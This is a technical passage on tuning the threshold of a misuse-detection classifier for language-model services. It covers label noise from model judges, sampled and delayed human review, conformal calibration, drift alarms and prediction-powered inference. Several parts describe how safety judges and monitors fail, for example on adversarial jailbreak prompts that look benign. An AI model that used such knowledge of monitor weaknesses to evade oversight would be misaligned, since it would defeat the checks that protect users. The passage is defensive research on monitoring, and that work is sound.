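*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a model judge with human experts on 270 responses. It reports false positives and false negatives as shares of all 270 responses, at 3.7% and 9.6%. Combined with the judge's 94.4% precision, these figures imply that it called about 13% of the safe responses unsafe and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge matched 86.4% of human labels, and its precision and recall imply that it called about 18% of non-hateful texts hateful. If the judges made errors at the same rates on flagged exchanges, the true false-positive rate would settle about 15% above target with the first judge and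 22% above with the second.

These estimates are probably too low for a misuse classifier. A benign exchange that one model has flagged already looks harmful in some way, so a second model is more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked model judges against 6,442 samples that people had verified. On typical adversarial tests, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. If a judge labeled half of the false positives as misuse, the loop would hold the true false-positive rate at twice the target.

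Other results are better. Several studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a model and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether responses gave usable harmful help. The model could compare each response with the original harmful request, and there was only one annotator, so this may be close to a best case. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, found 0.64. It attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised the figure only to 0.67.

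Automated evaluators also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three and finds kappas from 0.47 to 0.66, although they showed similar trends when averaged over many samples. Similar trends are useful for ranking models, but less so for a loop, which has to hold a particular rate, because each evaluator would give a different estimate of that rate.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of only 0.69 with each other. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three models reading the same written policy agreed unanimously more often than three human annotators did. Some annotators had filed conversations under a neighbouring category instead of applying the written definition. The models' agreement doesn't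 prove them right, since they may share a misreading.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces annotator disagreement to three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Training and clearer rules can reduce the first two. When annotators' values differ, for example over how much sexual information is acceptable, the developer has to decide what the label means.

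### Random errors and lasting bias

Some label errors average out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a similar feedback controller and proves that the effect of noise with an average of zero shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Noise that is only limited in size can leave a permanent bias as large as that limit.

A related experiment shows why accumulating errors helps against random noise. In *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, Xu (2026) used control rules to decide when a language model should rewrite its own instructions, with 10% of the feedback randomly wrong. On a task whose hidden rule kept reversing, a control rule that waited for errors to build up reached 89.7% accuracy with about 10 calls to the model that did the rewriting. A control rule that reacted to each error reached 90.2% but needed about 20 calls. Xu's system edited prompts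 instead of moving a threshold, and the noise was unbiased, so we can infer little from it about a biased judge.

A misuse judge's errors average to zero only if equal numbers go each way. The first example had 500 false positives and 80 caught misuse exchanges. If a judge called 10% of the false positives misuse, it would make 50 mistakes. To balance them, it would have to call 50 of the 80 misuse exchanges benign, an error rate of over 60%.

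Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, find a similar condition for the update rule used here. When some feedback is wrong, their bound on how far the long-run error rate can stray from its target includes the difference between the counts of the two kinds of feedback mistake.

When false positives are rare, flipping every label with the same probability raises the measured false-positive rate, because there are far more correct outcomes to flip. Suppose the loop takes a label for every benign exchange, and a random 0.1% of those labels are wrong. Even with nothing flagged, about 0.1% of exchanges would count as false positives, twice the 0.05% target. The loop would keep raising the threshold until the classifier flagged nothing, including misuse.

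A loop that uses labels only on flagged exchanges avoids this, because it ignores any label that calls an unflagged exchange a false positive. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' simpler repair ignores the reported outcome when the threshold moves beyond the range of possible scores, because the true outcome is then certain.

Their second repair estimates how often the feedback is wrong by occasionally setting the threshold to an extreme where the right answer is known. In an image-classification test with a 90% coverage target, uncorrected feedback produced needlessly large prediction sets, and both repairs brought coverage back to the target. The second repair would be hard to justify for a misuse classifier, which would have to flag nothing during most of these trials and everything during the rest.

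If the label error rate is known, the developer can correct for it with arithmetic. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, replaced 15% of the labels in an image test with random ones. Standard feedback missed its 90% coverage target by 8.4 percentage points, and its prediction sets contained 171 classes on average. Subtracting the expected effect of the random labels reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 classes.

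The equivalent for misuse flags is

estimated false positives = (J − rF) / (1 − m − r)

where F is the number of flags and J is the number that the judge calls benign. Suppose m is 30% and r is 10%. Of the 580 flags in the first example, the judge would call 358 benign: 350 of the 500 false positives and 8 of the 80 misuse exchanges. The formula gives (358 − 58) / 0.6, which is the correct 500.

The correction works only while m and r stay the same, and drift can change them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers about regulated advice and automated decisions into five other languages and found that one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages only about 80% of the time. A change in the languages people use could therefore change m even if their requests stayed the same. If m rose to 40% while the formula still assumed 30%, the true false-positive rate would settle 20%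 above target.

To keep m up to date, the developer can have experts find 100 recent false positives and check how many of them the judge called misuse. If m is 30%, this would measure it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, provided the experts are right.

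## Labels that are sampled, delayed or capped by review capacity

Even with correct labels, the loop can adjust wrongly if the labels are scarce or late. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and its reviewers never make mistakes but can read only 2,000 flags a day. At the rates in the first example, the classifier flags about 5,800 exchanges a day. About 5,000 of them are false positives, which puts the false-positive rate on its 0.05% target.

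### A queue that never empties

The worst mistake is to count unreviewed flags as correct. Even if every reviewed flag were a false positive, the measured rate couldn't exceed 2,000 in 10 million, or 0.02%. That is below the target, so the loop would keep lowering the threshold. This would produce more flags and lengthen the queue, but it couldn't raise the measured rate to the target.

The table shows an example with normally distributed benign scores, one update a day and a gain of 0.0001. The target allows 5,000 false positives a day, but reviewers can confirm at most 2,000, so each update lowers the threshold by 0.3.

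| Day | Threshold | False positives that day | Unreviewed false positives by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 36,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 183,000 | 312,000 |
| 7 | 1.49 | 681,000 | 1,360,000 |

After a week, the reviewers would need almost two years to clear the queue. The long-run guarantee does not apply, because its proof requires the threshold to rise once the classifier flags everything, and here the threshold would keep falling. If the developer hired enough people after the first week to clear the queue, the late labels would raise the threshold by about 136, and the classifier would flag nothing.

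Freezing the threshold while the queue is full would prevent all this, but a frozen threshold can't follow drift.

### Weighting the labels that arrive

The standard repair is to update only on labelled exchanges and to make each update larger. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed it for robots that learn from a person who corrects them only some of the time. If an exchange has probability p of getting a label, the rule for a labelled exchange becomes

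q(t+1) = q(t) + (η/p)(err(t) − α)

and an unlabelled exchange leaves the threshold where it is.

Dividing the step size by p keeps the update unbiased. Each exchange moves the threshold by (η/p)(err(t) − α) with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average move is η(err(t) − α), the same as if every exchange had a label. The correction for verification bias in medicine uses the same weights. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, as Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*.

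If p is the same for every exchange, dividing by it has the same effect as raising the gain. The weights matter when p varies. If reviewers read 40% of the flags in English and 10% of those in Hindi, then without weights a false positive in Hindi would count a quarter as much as one in English.

The drawback is much larger steps. Suppose a developer labels a random 0.1% of all traffic, or 10,000 exchanges a day, and uses a gain of 0.005. Then η/p is 5. If scores run from 0 to 1, a single false positive pushes the threshold far above any possible score. The classifier flags nothing until nearly 2,000 further benign labels have brought the threshold back into range, which takes almost five hours.

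Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this with Amazon's share price, when their method received the true price only 10% of the time. At their highest learning rate, dividing by p gave about the same coverage as not dividing, but much wider intervals. At lower learning rates, dividing improved coverage and the intervals stayed narrow.

### What the guarantees assume

For scores with a range of B, Hou and colleagues give the guarantee as

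|expected false-positive rate − α| ≤ (B/η + 1/p) / T

where p is now the lowest labelling probability that any exchange has. That probability may depend on the exchange and on everything that came before it, but it must be known and must stay above zero, and each exchange needs its own independent random draw.

To prevent the jumps in the last example, the developer could cut the gain to 0.000005, so that η/p is 0.005 again. Guaranteeing a rate within 0.01 percentage points of the target would then take about two billion exchanges. Two million of those would have labels, as many as were needed when every exchange had one, because weighting removes the bias from missing labels but doesn't replace the information in them. Collecting two million labels at 2,000 a day would take nearly three years.

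The guarantee also holds only on average across possible random samples. If reviewers label 2,000 random exchanges a day, they find one false positive a day on average, and none on more than a third of days.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge about the scores to the weighted rule and proves a similar bound. The method was tested on using radio signals to locate devices in three buildings, with labelling probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. Its miss rate converged to the 10% target over 2,400 predictions. A Bayesian method that used the same kind of prior knowledge, but had no long-run guarantee, finished with a miss rate above the target.

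Skalse and colleagues assume the least feedback, because their method gets labels only for the inputs it passes on. Over T rounds, the method requests labels at a fixed rate of about T^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that also shrinks as T^(−1/3). For 10 million exchanges, T^(−1/3) is 0.46%, which means about 46,000 labels and, ignoring constants, a possible shortfall of roughly nine times a 0.05% target. They also prove that varying the labelling rate can't improve on a fixed rate in the worst case. Their proof assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to the threshold.

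### Sampling only the flags

A false-positive loop can avoid most of this cost. Unflagged exchanges need no labels, so p is effectively 1 for them and only the flags need sampling. With 2,000 reviews for 5,800 flags, p is 34% and the rule becomes:

- A reviewed flag that turns out to be benign raises the threshold by 2.9 × η(1 − α).
- An unflagged exchange lowers it by ηα.
- A flag that is unreviewed, or that turns out to be misuse, leaves it unchanged.

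The smallest p is now 34% instead of 0.1%. With a gain of 0.005, the same guarantee takes about two million exchanges but only about 400 reviews.

The developer has to recalculate p whenever the number of flags changes. If benign scores drift up by half a standard deviation, the classifier flags about 27,000 exchanges a day, and 2,000 reviews cover only 7% of them. A loop that still used p = 34% would measure a false-positive rate of 0.056% when the true rate is 0.26%.

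Reviewers also have to pick flags at random. In the example, about half of all false positives score within 0.2 of the threshold. If reviewers start with the highest scores and run out of time, the flags near the threshold have no chance of being labeled, and weighting the other labels can't correct for their absence.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) simulates such a failure in a system whose own choices determine which outcomes appear in its logs. As the simulated shift grew, an ordinary loop's error rate stayed on target in the logged data but moved further from target on the full set of cases. A weighted loop did almost as well as an ideal benchmark on the full set. The weights work only if the logs record everything that influenced which cases got labels, so a reviewer who skips flags that look tedious would make them unreliable.

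Some customers' flags can never be labelled because the developer can't read their conversations. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) describes a method that could help. It calibrates each series in a related group on the latest outcomes of its peers, giving more weight to peers with a similar history, so it keeps working when a series' own labels stop. A developer could use labels from similar customers to set the threshold for a bank whose conversations it can't read. But without labels from the bank, nobody could check that those customers were similar.

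### Why late labels make the threshold swing

When labels arrive late, the loop keeps correcting an error it has already corrected, because the labels still reflect the old threshold.

Let x(t) be the distance between the threshold and its correct value on day t, and let k be the share of a measured error that one daily update corrects. If labels take D days to arrive, then for small errors

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−D)

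Without a delay, the error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. With a delay, the error shrinks only if

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2D + 1)))

The limit comes from the borderline case, in which the threshold swings back and forth forever by the same amount. The threshold then moves like the height of a point that travels round a circle of radius 1, turning through an angle θ each day. Each day's correction must match the point's movement in both length and direction. The movement has length 2 sin(θ/2) and the correction has length k, so k = 2 sin(θ/2). Measured from the line between the centre and the point's current position, the movement is at an angle of 90° + θ/2. The correction points directly away from where the point was D days ago, which is at an angle of 180° − Dθ. Setting the two angles equal gives θ = 180°/(2D + 1), and substituting this into the equation for k gives the limit. *Optimality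 and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the same condition in another form, for a mathematical model of harvesting.

The last column of the table gives the highest k at which a small error fades without the threshold overshooting.

| Days until labels arrive | Limit for stability | Limit for no overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
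| 14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

When review takes seven days, k must therefore stay below about 0.21 instead of 2. At the limit, θ is 12°, so a full swing takes 30 days. A developer who saw the false-positive rate rise and fall every month might blame the traffic when the loop was the cause. At a k of 0.05 the rate does not swing, but the loop takes about five weeks to correct 90% of a sudden change.

### How the scores set k

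A developer chooses the gain, not k. The two are related by

k = gain × exchanges per day × density of benign scores at the threshold

The density measures how much the false-positive rate changes when the threshold moves. In the normal-distribution example it is about 0.0018 at a threshold of 3.29, so raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the false-positive rate by about 0.0018 percentage points. With 10 million exchanges a day, k stays below 0.21 only if the gain is below about 0.00001, roughly a thousandth of the 0.01 used in earlier examples.

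Drift also changes the density. If the benign mean rises by half a standard deviation, the density at the old threshold more than quadruples, and so does k. A loop with a k of 0.1 before the drift should be stable with a seven-day delay, but this drift would make it overshoot. The loop makes no correction for more than a week, then makes eight full corrections of 0.12 each, all based on labels from before the threshold moved. The threshold peaks at about 4.4 instead of stopping at 3.79. With misuse scores centred on 4, recall falls to about 35%, compared with 58% at the correct threshold.

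The threshold takes at least three weeks to come back down. The measured false-positive rate can't fall below zero, so it can be at most 0.05 percentage points under the 0.05% target. The loop can therefore lower the threshold by at most 0.028 a day, although it raised the threshold by 0.12 a day.

Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, ran into the same overshoot and capped their step size at 0.5 divided by the delay, which they describe as a tuning heuristic. In one test, they predicted which of about 200,000 consumer complaints to a US regulator would end in a payment, assuming that labels arrived after 15 days, or 60 if the company responded late. For a 15-day delay, the cap is 1/30, about a third of the stability limit. That comparison assumes the error rate changes one for one with the threshold, so a developer of a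 misuse classifier would have to cap k instead of the gain.

### Splitting the loop by weekday

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a design that avoids this kind of overshoot. With a seven-day delay, it amounts to a separate loop for each day of the week. Labels for one Monday's exchanges adjust only the next Monday's threshold, so each loop receives the result of one correction before it makes another, and k can again be as high as 2. But each loop updates only once a week and uses only a seventh of the labels.

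They find that the best gain still follows the square-root rule from Gibbs and Candès's analysis, but it now depends on the expected change over the whole delay. In this design, a longer delay can therefore require larger steps, because the traffic has more time to drift before the labels arrive.

They also simulated delays of 1 to 40 steps. When forecast errors were independent, the delay made no difference and higher gains only widened the intervals. When errors persisted over time, feedback was useful if the delay was shorter than the time they persisted, and most of the benefit had gone once the two were about equal. After sudden shifts, longer delays worsened the temporary loss of coverage. By the same reasoning, week-old labels can help with a change in traffic that lasts for months, but they would be of little use against a two-day spike.

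A delay also makes the worst-case guarantee almost meaningless at a 0.05% target. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that a delay of up to D steps adds (D + 1)/T to the bound on the long-run error after T steps. With daily updates and a seven-day delay, this term alone takes 80,000 days, or about 220 years, to fall to 0.01 percentage points. The bound is this loose because it covers traffic so unusual that the classifier flags every benign exchange for a week before the first label arrives, a failure that a flag-rate alarm would catch within minutes.

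### Choosing which cases to follow up

Wang and Simeone mainly study a limit on how many cases can wait for a label at once. If the system drops a case before its label arrives, the label is lost. The obvious policy of dropping the oldest cases to keep the newest therefore loses every label that takes longer to arrive than its case stays in the queue.

They tested this on tumour detection in medical images, with a 10% target for the share of each tumour missed and an average delay of 32 steps. Keeping only the newest cases left the miss rate close to 100% when there was room for one case, and reached the target only when there was room for eight or more.

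Their own method picks cases at random and, in its simplest version, follows each one until its label arrives. It then weights the label by one divided by the probability of following that case. Picking more cases brings in more labels but fills the queue more often, and a full queue loses labels that the weights don't account for. One variant that overfilled its queue missed the target for this reason. With room for K cases and a maximum delay of D, the best balance gives an error that shrinks in proportion to

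(D/T)^(K/(K+1))

With room for one case, the rate is the square root of D/T, and it improves quickly as K grows. The room needed to match an unlimited queue grows only with the logarithm of T/D.

For misuse review, this suggests selecting flags at random on arrival and finishing every one selected, even if newer flags look more urgent. A more efficient version of the method drops cases that take too long, but it assumes each delay is independent of the others. In an image-classification test where long delays came in runs, its error approached twice the target. Review teams have similar runs of long delays during holidays and after incidents. Hard cases probably also take longer to decide, so dropping slow ones would bias the labels towards easy cases.

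### The fastest drift a review budget can follow

Scarce labels call for small steps, while fast drift calls for large ones. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) puts the conflict in one expression. With a constant step size η, the bound on the average squared distance from a moving target settles at

ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))²

where σ² is the noise in each update, Δ is how far the target moves per step, and μ measures how strongly an update pulls back towards it, which is the role that score density plays here. The first part grows with the step size and the second shrinks. No step size makes both small. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a related problem, plus a start-up cost that larger steps reduce.

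If each update uses an eighth as many labels, the noise σ² is eight times as large. The step size that minimises the expression is then half as large, and the typical distance from the target doubles.

The table below applies this to the running example. Assuming daily updates and steady drift in benign scores, it shows how fast the scores can drift while the false-positive rate typically stays within about 25% of its target. This tolerance allows a threshold error of about 0.07. For delayed labels, the table uses a k low enough to avoid overshoot. The figures are rough calculations.

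| Labels per day | Days until labels arrive | False positives found per day | Fastest drift, in standard deviations per day | Time to drift by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random exchanges | 0 | 1 | 0.003 | 5 months |
| 2,000 random exchanges | 7 | 1 | 0.002 | 7 to 8 months |
| 2,000 random flags | 7 | 1,700 | 0.003 | 5 months |
| 50 random flags | 7 | 43 | 0.003 | 5 months |
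| 50 random flags | 1 | 43 | 0.017 | 1 month |
| 2,000 random flags | 0 | 1,700 | 0.07 | 1 week |

When reviewers label random exchanges, the main limit is the shortage of false positives. When they label flagged exchanges and review takes seven days, the limit is almost entirely the delay, and cutting reviews from 2,000 to 50 makes hardly any difference. Fifty flags reviewed within a day let the loop follow drift about five times as fast as 2,000 flags reviewed within a week. Before hiring more reviewers, a developer with a weekly backlog should therefore try reviewing a small random sample of its flags as soon as they arrive.

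Zhao and colleagues' robot asked its teacher for more corrections when its uncertainty rose, and so it learned a new way of wiping a surface faster than a robot with an older method. A developer with limited review capacity could likewise review more flags when the threshold starts to move, as long as each label's weight reflects the labelling probability at the time.

None of these budgets prevents damage from a sudden change. If benign scores jump by half a standard deviation overnight and labels take a week, the classifier wrongly flags about 150,000 more exchanges than its target allows before the loop makes its first correction.

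## Ways to steer the threshold with few or no labels

A developer whose labels are scarce or late can leave the threshold alone until there is good evidence for moving it. This avoids most of the overshoot that late labels cause, and it saves reviewers' time for labels that a decision depends on. The flag-rate loop needs no labels, but it loses recall when misuse surges. The alternatives need few labels, but each relies on an assumption that some kind of drift can break.

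### Calibrating once, with a margin

The simplest method sets the threshold on a sample of benign exchanges and leaves it there. A threshold that flags exactly the target share of the sample is slightly too lenient on average, so conformal calibration adds a margin. If a threshold flags k of n benign exchanges, the developer may use it only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target false-positive rate. If the next benign exchange comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores. With the threshold at the (k + 1)-th highest score in the sample, the classifier flags the new exchange only if it ranks in the top k + 1. The probability of that is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

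Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested this rule on about 40,000 legitimate, phishing and spam emails. With a 1% target and 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, the threshold could flag at most 19 of those 2,000. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a threshold tuned in the usual way flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

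With GPT-4o as the classifier, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so moving the threshold changed the false-positive rate in large steps. One setting flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next flagged 1.5%. An integral loop with a 1% target would keep switching between the two, so the same email could pass at one moment and be flagged the next. Averaging three GPT-4o answers per email produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%. A fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 distinct scores hardly needed the conformal rule, because the usual threshold already flagged only 0.8% of legitimate emails.

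The rule holds the false-positive rate on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare the rule with a stricter version that keeps the true rate under the target with, say, 95% confidence. They applied both to scores that update while a model is writing. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, both versions kept the false-positive rate within the target, but recall stayed below 80% with Llama Guard as the classifier. Recall was close to 100% on another dataset, where the classifier had been trained for the task.

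The stricter version needs more benign examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum as

n ≥ log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 benign examples at a 5% target and 5,990 at a 0.05% target. With only the minimum, the developer has to set the threshold at the highest benign score in the sample. At the 0.05% target, the false-positive rate would then average 0.017%, a third of the target. If benign scores are around 0 and misuse scores around 4, as in earlier examples, recall would be about 66%, compared with 76% when the false-positive rate is exactly on target. Raising the average false-positive rate to 0.04% would take about 115,000 benign exchanges.

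Reviewers could rank 115,000 recent exchanges by score and read down from the highest until they had found 45 benign ones. The score of the 45th benign exchange is the threshold. At the prevalence in the first example, they would read only about 55 exchanges, the 45 benign ones and about 10 that were misuse.

The examples also have to be independent. Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations, and counted ten attempts at one task as a single example because attempts at the same task resemble each other. On one benchmark this left 23 benign tasks, too few for even a 10% target, so Gao set no threshold. Similarly, a developer would learn less from 115,000 exchanges with a few heavy users than from the same number with many users.

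This method can't handle drift in benign traffic. When Bista and colleagues calibrated the fine-tuned classifier on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. On AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in the data they read, Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Even a little drift can matter when the target is strict. If 0.2% of benign traffic were replaced by a new kind that the classifier always flags, a 0.05% false-positive rate would rise to 0.25%.

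Schirmer and colleagues also calibrate on unsafe examples to limit misses. For a miss rate of at most 20% at 95% confidence, Gao's formula gives a minimum of only 14 misuse examples. These examples would have to resemble real misuse, including the misuse that the classifier doesn't catch.

### Watching the scores for drift

A developer who calibrates once needs to know when to do it again. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with stored reference scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest value, over all scores x, of

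|share of recent scores below x − share of reference scores below x|

Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without drift, recorded the highest value in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment had 800 runs across four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each run began with 500 benign prompts, followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The alarm went off in every run, but in 106 runs it went off before the change or on a matching stream that had no change, so detection was validated in 86.8% of runs. With the shorter window, the alarm took 39.7 prompts on average to go off.

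The delay depended on the classifier and the shift. Detecting paraphrased requests took 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, which is built on a language model. But DeBERTa was slower than ShieldGemma to detect prompts with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to fool a classifier).

Switching from benign to mostly harmful traffic is a far larger change than most developers would expect. When Leong simulated streams in which only part of the traffic changed, the alarm reached 80% detection only if at least 20% of the traffic changed. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations, could detect a 4% change after about 930 prompts. However, its false-alarm rate on varied benign traffic is unclear, because two runs of the same experiment gave roughly 100% and 7%.

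Varied benign traffic also caused problems for the main alarm. When Leong mixed chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The alarm therefore needs reference scores from real traffic but not labels.

An alarm means that the scores have changed, but the classifier may be just as accurate as before. The classifier can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm. Leong collected 22 attack prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. Their scores looked like those of benign prompts, and DeBERTa's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

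The statistic also works poorly for strict thresholds, because it compares whole distributions. If benign scores drift up by half a standard deviation, the largest gap is about 0.2, close to an alarm limit of 0.187 that Leong used in one test. But if 0.2% of benign traffic turns into something the classifier always flags, the gap is only 0.002, far too small to notice in 100 scores. The flag rate shows this second change much sooner, because flags in 10,000 benign exchanges would rise from about 5 to about 25.

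### Reusing old labels after an alarm

After an alarm, the developer needs a new threshold but has no labels from the new traffic. Reweighting the old calibration set, which is already labeled, can help. Suppose coding prompts make up 10% of the calibration set and 30% of new traffic. Counting each coding prompt three times, and every other prompt 0.78 times, gives the calibration set the same share of coding prompts as the new traffic. The developer then applies the conformal rule to the weighted set.

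Reweighting an old labeled set assumes that the same prompt would still get the same label, so it can't handle a policy change. The old set also has to contain some of every kind of prompt in the new traffic, because reweighting can't make up for a kind that is missing.

Real prompts don't come sorted into categories, so Leong instead trained a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a safety classifier computes to represent a text. The more an old prompt looked like a new one, the higher the weight it got. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

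For three of the four safety classifiers, the weights had no effect, and the system reported no error. The second classifier, which distinguished old prompts from new ones, separated them perfectly, so every old prompt received the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as none. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only a few hundred prompts. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if they differ only by chance. In a check where both groups came from the same traffic, the second classifier correctly classified 94% of the prompts it had trained on but did little better than guessing on others.

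Leong's repair was to reduce the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The second classifier could then no longer separate the groups perfectly. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage (the share of prompts for which the method's set of possible labels included the true one) changed as follows:

| | Original embeddings | 32 dimensions | Target |
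|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 55.5% | 88.5% | 90% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% | 90% |

The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma with 64 dimensions, and they collapsed for both with 128. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreak prompts. The calibration prompts were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the table isn't evidence about false positives when benign traffic drifts.

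Unequal weights also reduce how much information a calibration set carries. After the repair, Llama Guard's 300 calibration prompts carried about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. That may be enough for a 10% error rate, but at a 0.05% target the conformal rule needs at least 1,999 benign examples before it can flag anything. If the weights were as uneven as Llama Guard's, the developer would need about 30,000 labelled prompts to match 1,999 equally weighted ones.

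### Moving only when a confidence bound allows

Confidence bounds can also control each move of the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues use one in the system described earlier, in which experts help to detect unfamiliar inputs. It limits misses, which the paper calls false positives, and lets more inputs through only if

estimated miss rate + margin ≤ limit

While experts are still labelling everything, the margin in the experiments is

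0.5 × √[(ln ln(0.75N) + 1.6) / N]

where N is the number of unfamiliar inputs found so far. The slowly growing ln ln term allows for the fact that the system checks after every input, which gives it many chances to be misled by luck. When Vishwakarma and colleagues left the margin out, the system broke its limit.

With a 5% limit, the formula requires about 330 cases before the system can let anything through, close to the 354 in their simulations. A 20% limit would require only about 16. If misuse made up one exchange in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 160,000 exchanges to find 16 cases, rather than the 3.5 million calculated earlier.

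The constants in this margin come from simulations. With the constants from the proof, the same calculation gives about 17,000 cases for a 5% limit and 1,000 candidate thresholds. The experiments are therefore evidence for a version of the method that needs fewer cases than the version with the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover drift. In principle, drift in benign traffic or in the prevalence of misuse doesn't affect a limit on misses, because neither changes the scores of misuse. New kinds of misuse do affect it, though a window of recent cases can help track them. A window of 5,000 cases detected a change sooner than one of 10,000, but it left the margin too wide for the threshold to get close to its best value. If one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, even the shorter window would span 50 million exchanges.

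*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the system to also retrain the scoring function on the unfamiliar inputs that experts find. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can push the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs further apart. The system replaces its scoring function only if the new one recognises familiar inputs better by more than a statistical margin.

Yamada and colleagues prove that a variant of the system stays within its limit if the unfamiliar inputs don't change. The variant estimates the miss rate using only labels that arrive after the current scoring function was trained, so that the function isn't tested on examples it learned from. Each update therefore restarts the label count, which would require a lot of labeling when misuse is rare.

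The same idea would require much less reviewing for false positives, because reviewers would need to read only flagged items. A developer could lower the threshold only when an upper bound on the false-positive rate stayed under the target. The threshold would usually be a little too high, which would reduce recall somewhat.

### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

A model can judge every flag, but a loop that relies on it inherits its bias. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that removes this bias with a small random sample that people also label. With 1 for benign and 0 for misuse, the estimated share of flags that are benign is

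average of the judge's labels on all flags + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

The service with 10 million exchanges a day has 5,800 flags, of which 5,000 are false positives. If the judge calls 30% of the false positives misuse and 10% of the flagged misuse benign, it labels 3,580 flags benign, or 61.7%. People then label 200 random flags. On average, they find about 52 benign flags that the judge called misuse and about 3 misuse flags that it called benign. The correction adds (52 − 3)/200, or 24.5 percentage points, which raises the benign share to 86.2% and gives the right total of 5,000 false positives.

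The table compares this judge with one that misjudges 5% of each kind of flag, and with no judge. Its figures are calculations for this example.

| | Judge alone | With 200 human labels, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 5,000 | 140 |
| Judge wrong about 5% of each kind | 4,790 | 5,000 | 90 |
| Judge wrong about 30% and 10% | 3,580 | 5,000 | 190 |

The better judge makes 200 human labels as informative as about 490. Adding the worse judge makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone, because the correction has to remove so many mistakes. In this example, a judge helps only if it is wrong about fewer than roughly 12% of flags. A refined version of the method gives the judge's labels less weight when they are unreliable, which would reduce the standard error with the worse judge to about 130.

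An earlier correction for judge bias also gave the right estimate, but it relied on the judge's error rates staying the same. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's errors on each new sample, so it still works if drift changes the error rates. It requires a random sample and correct human labels.

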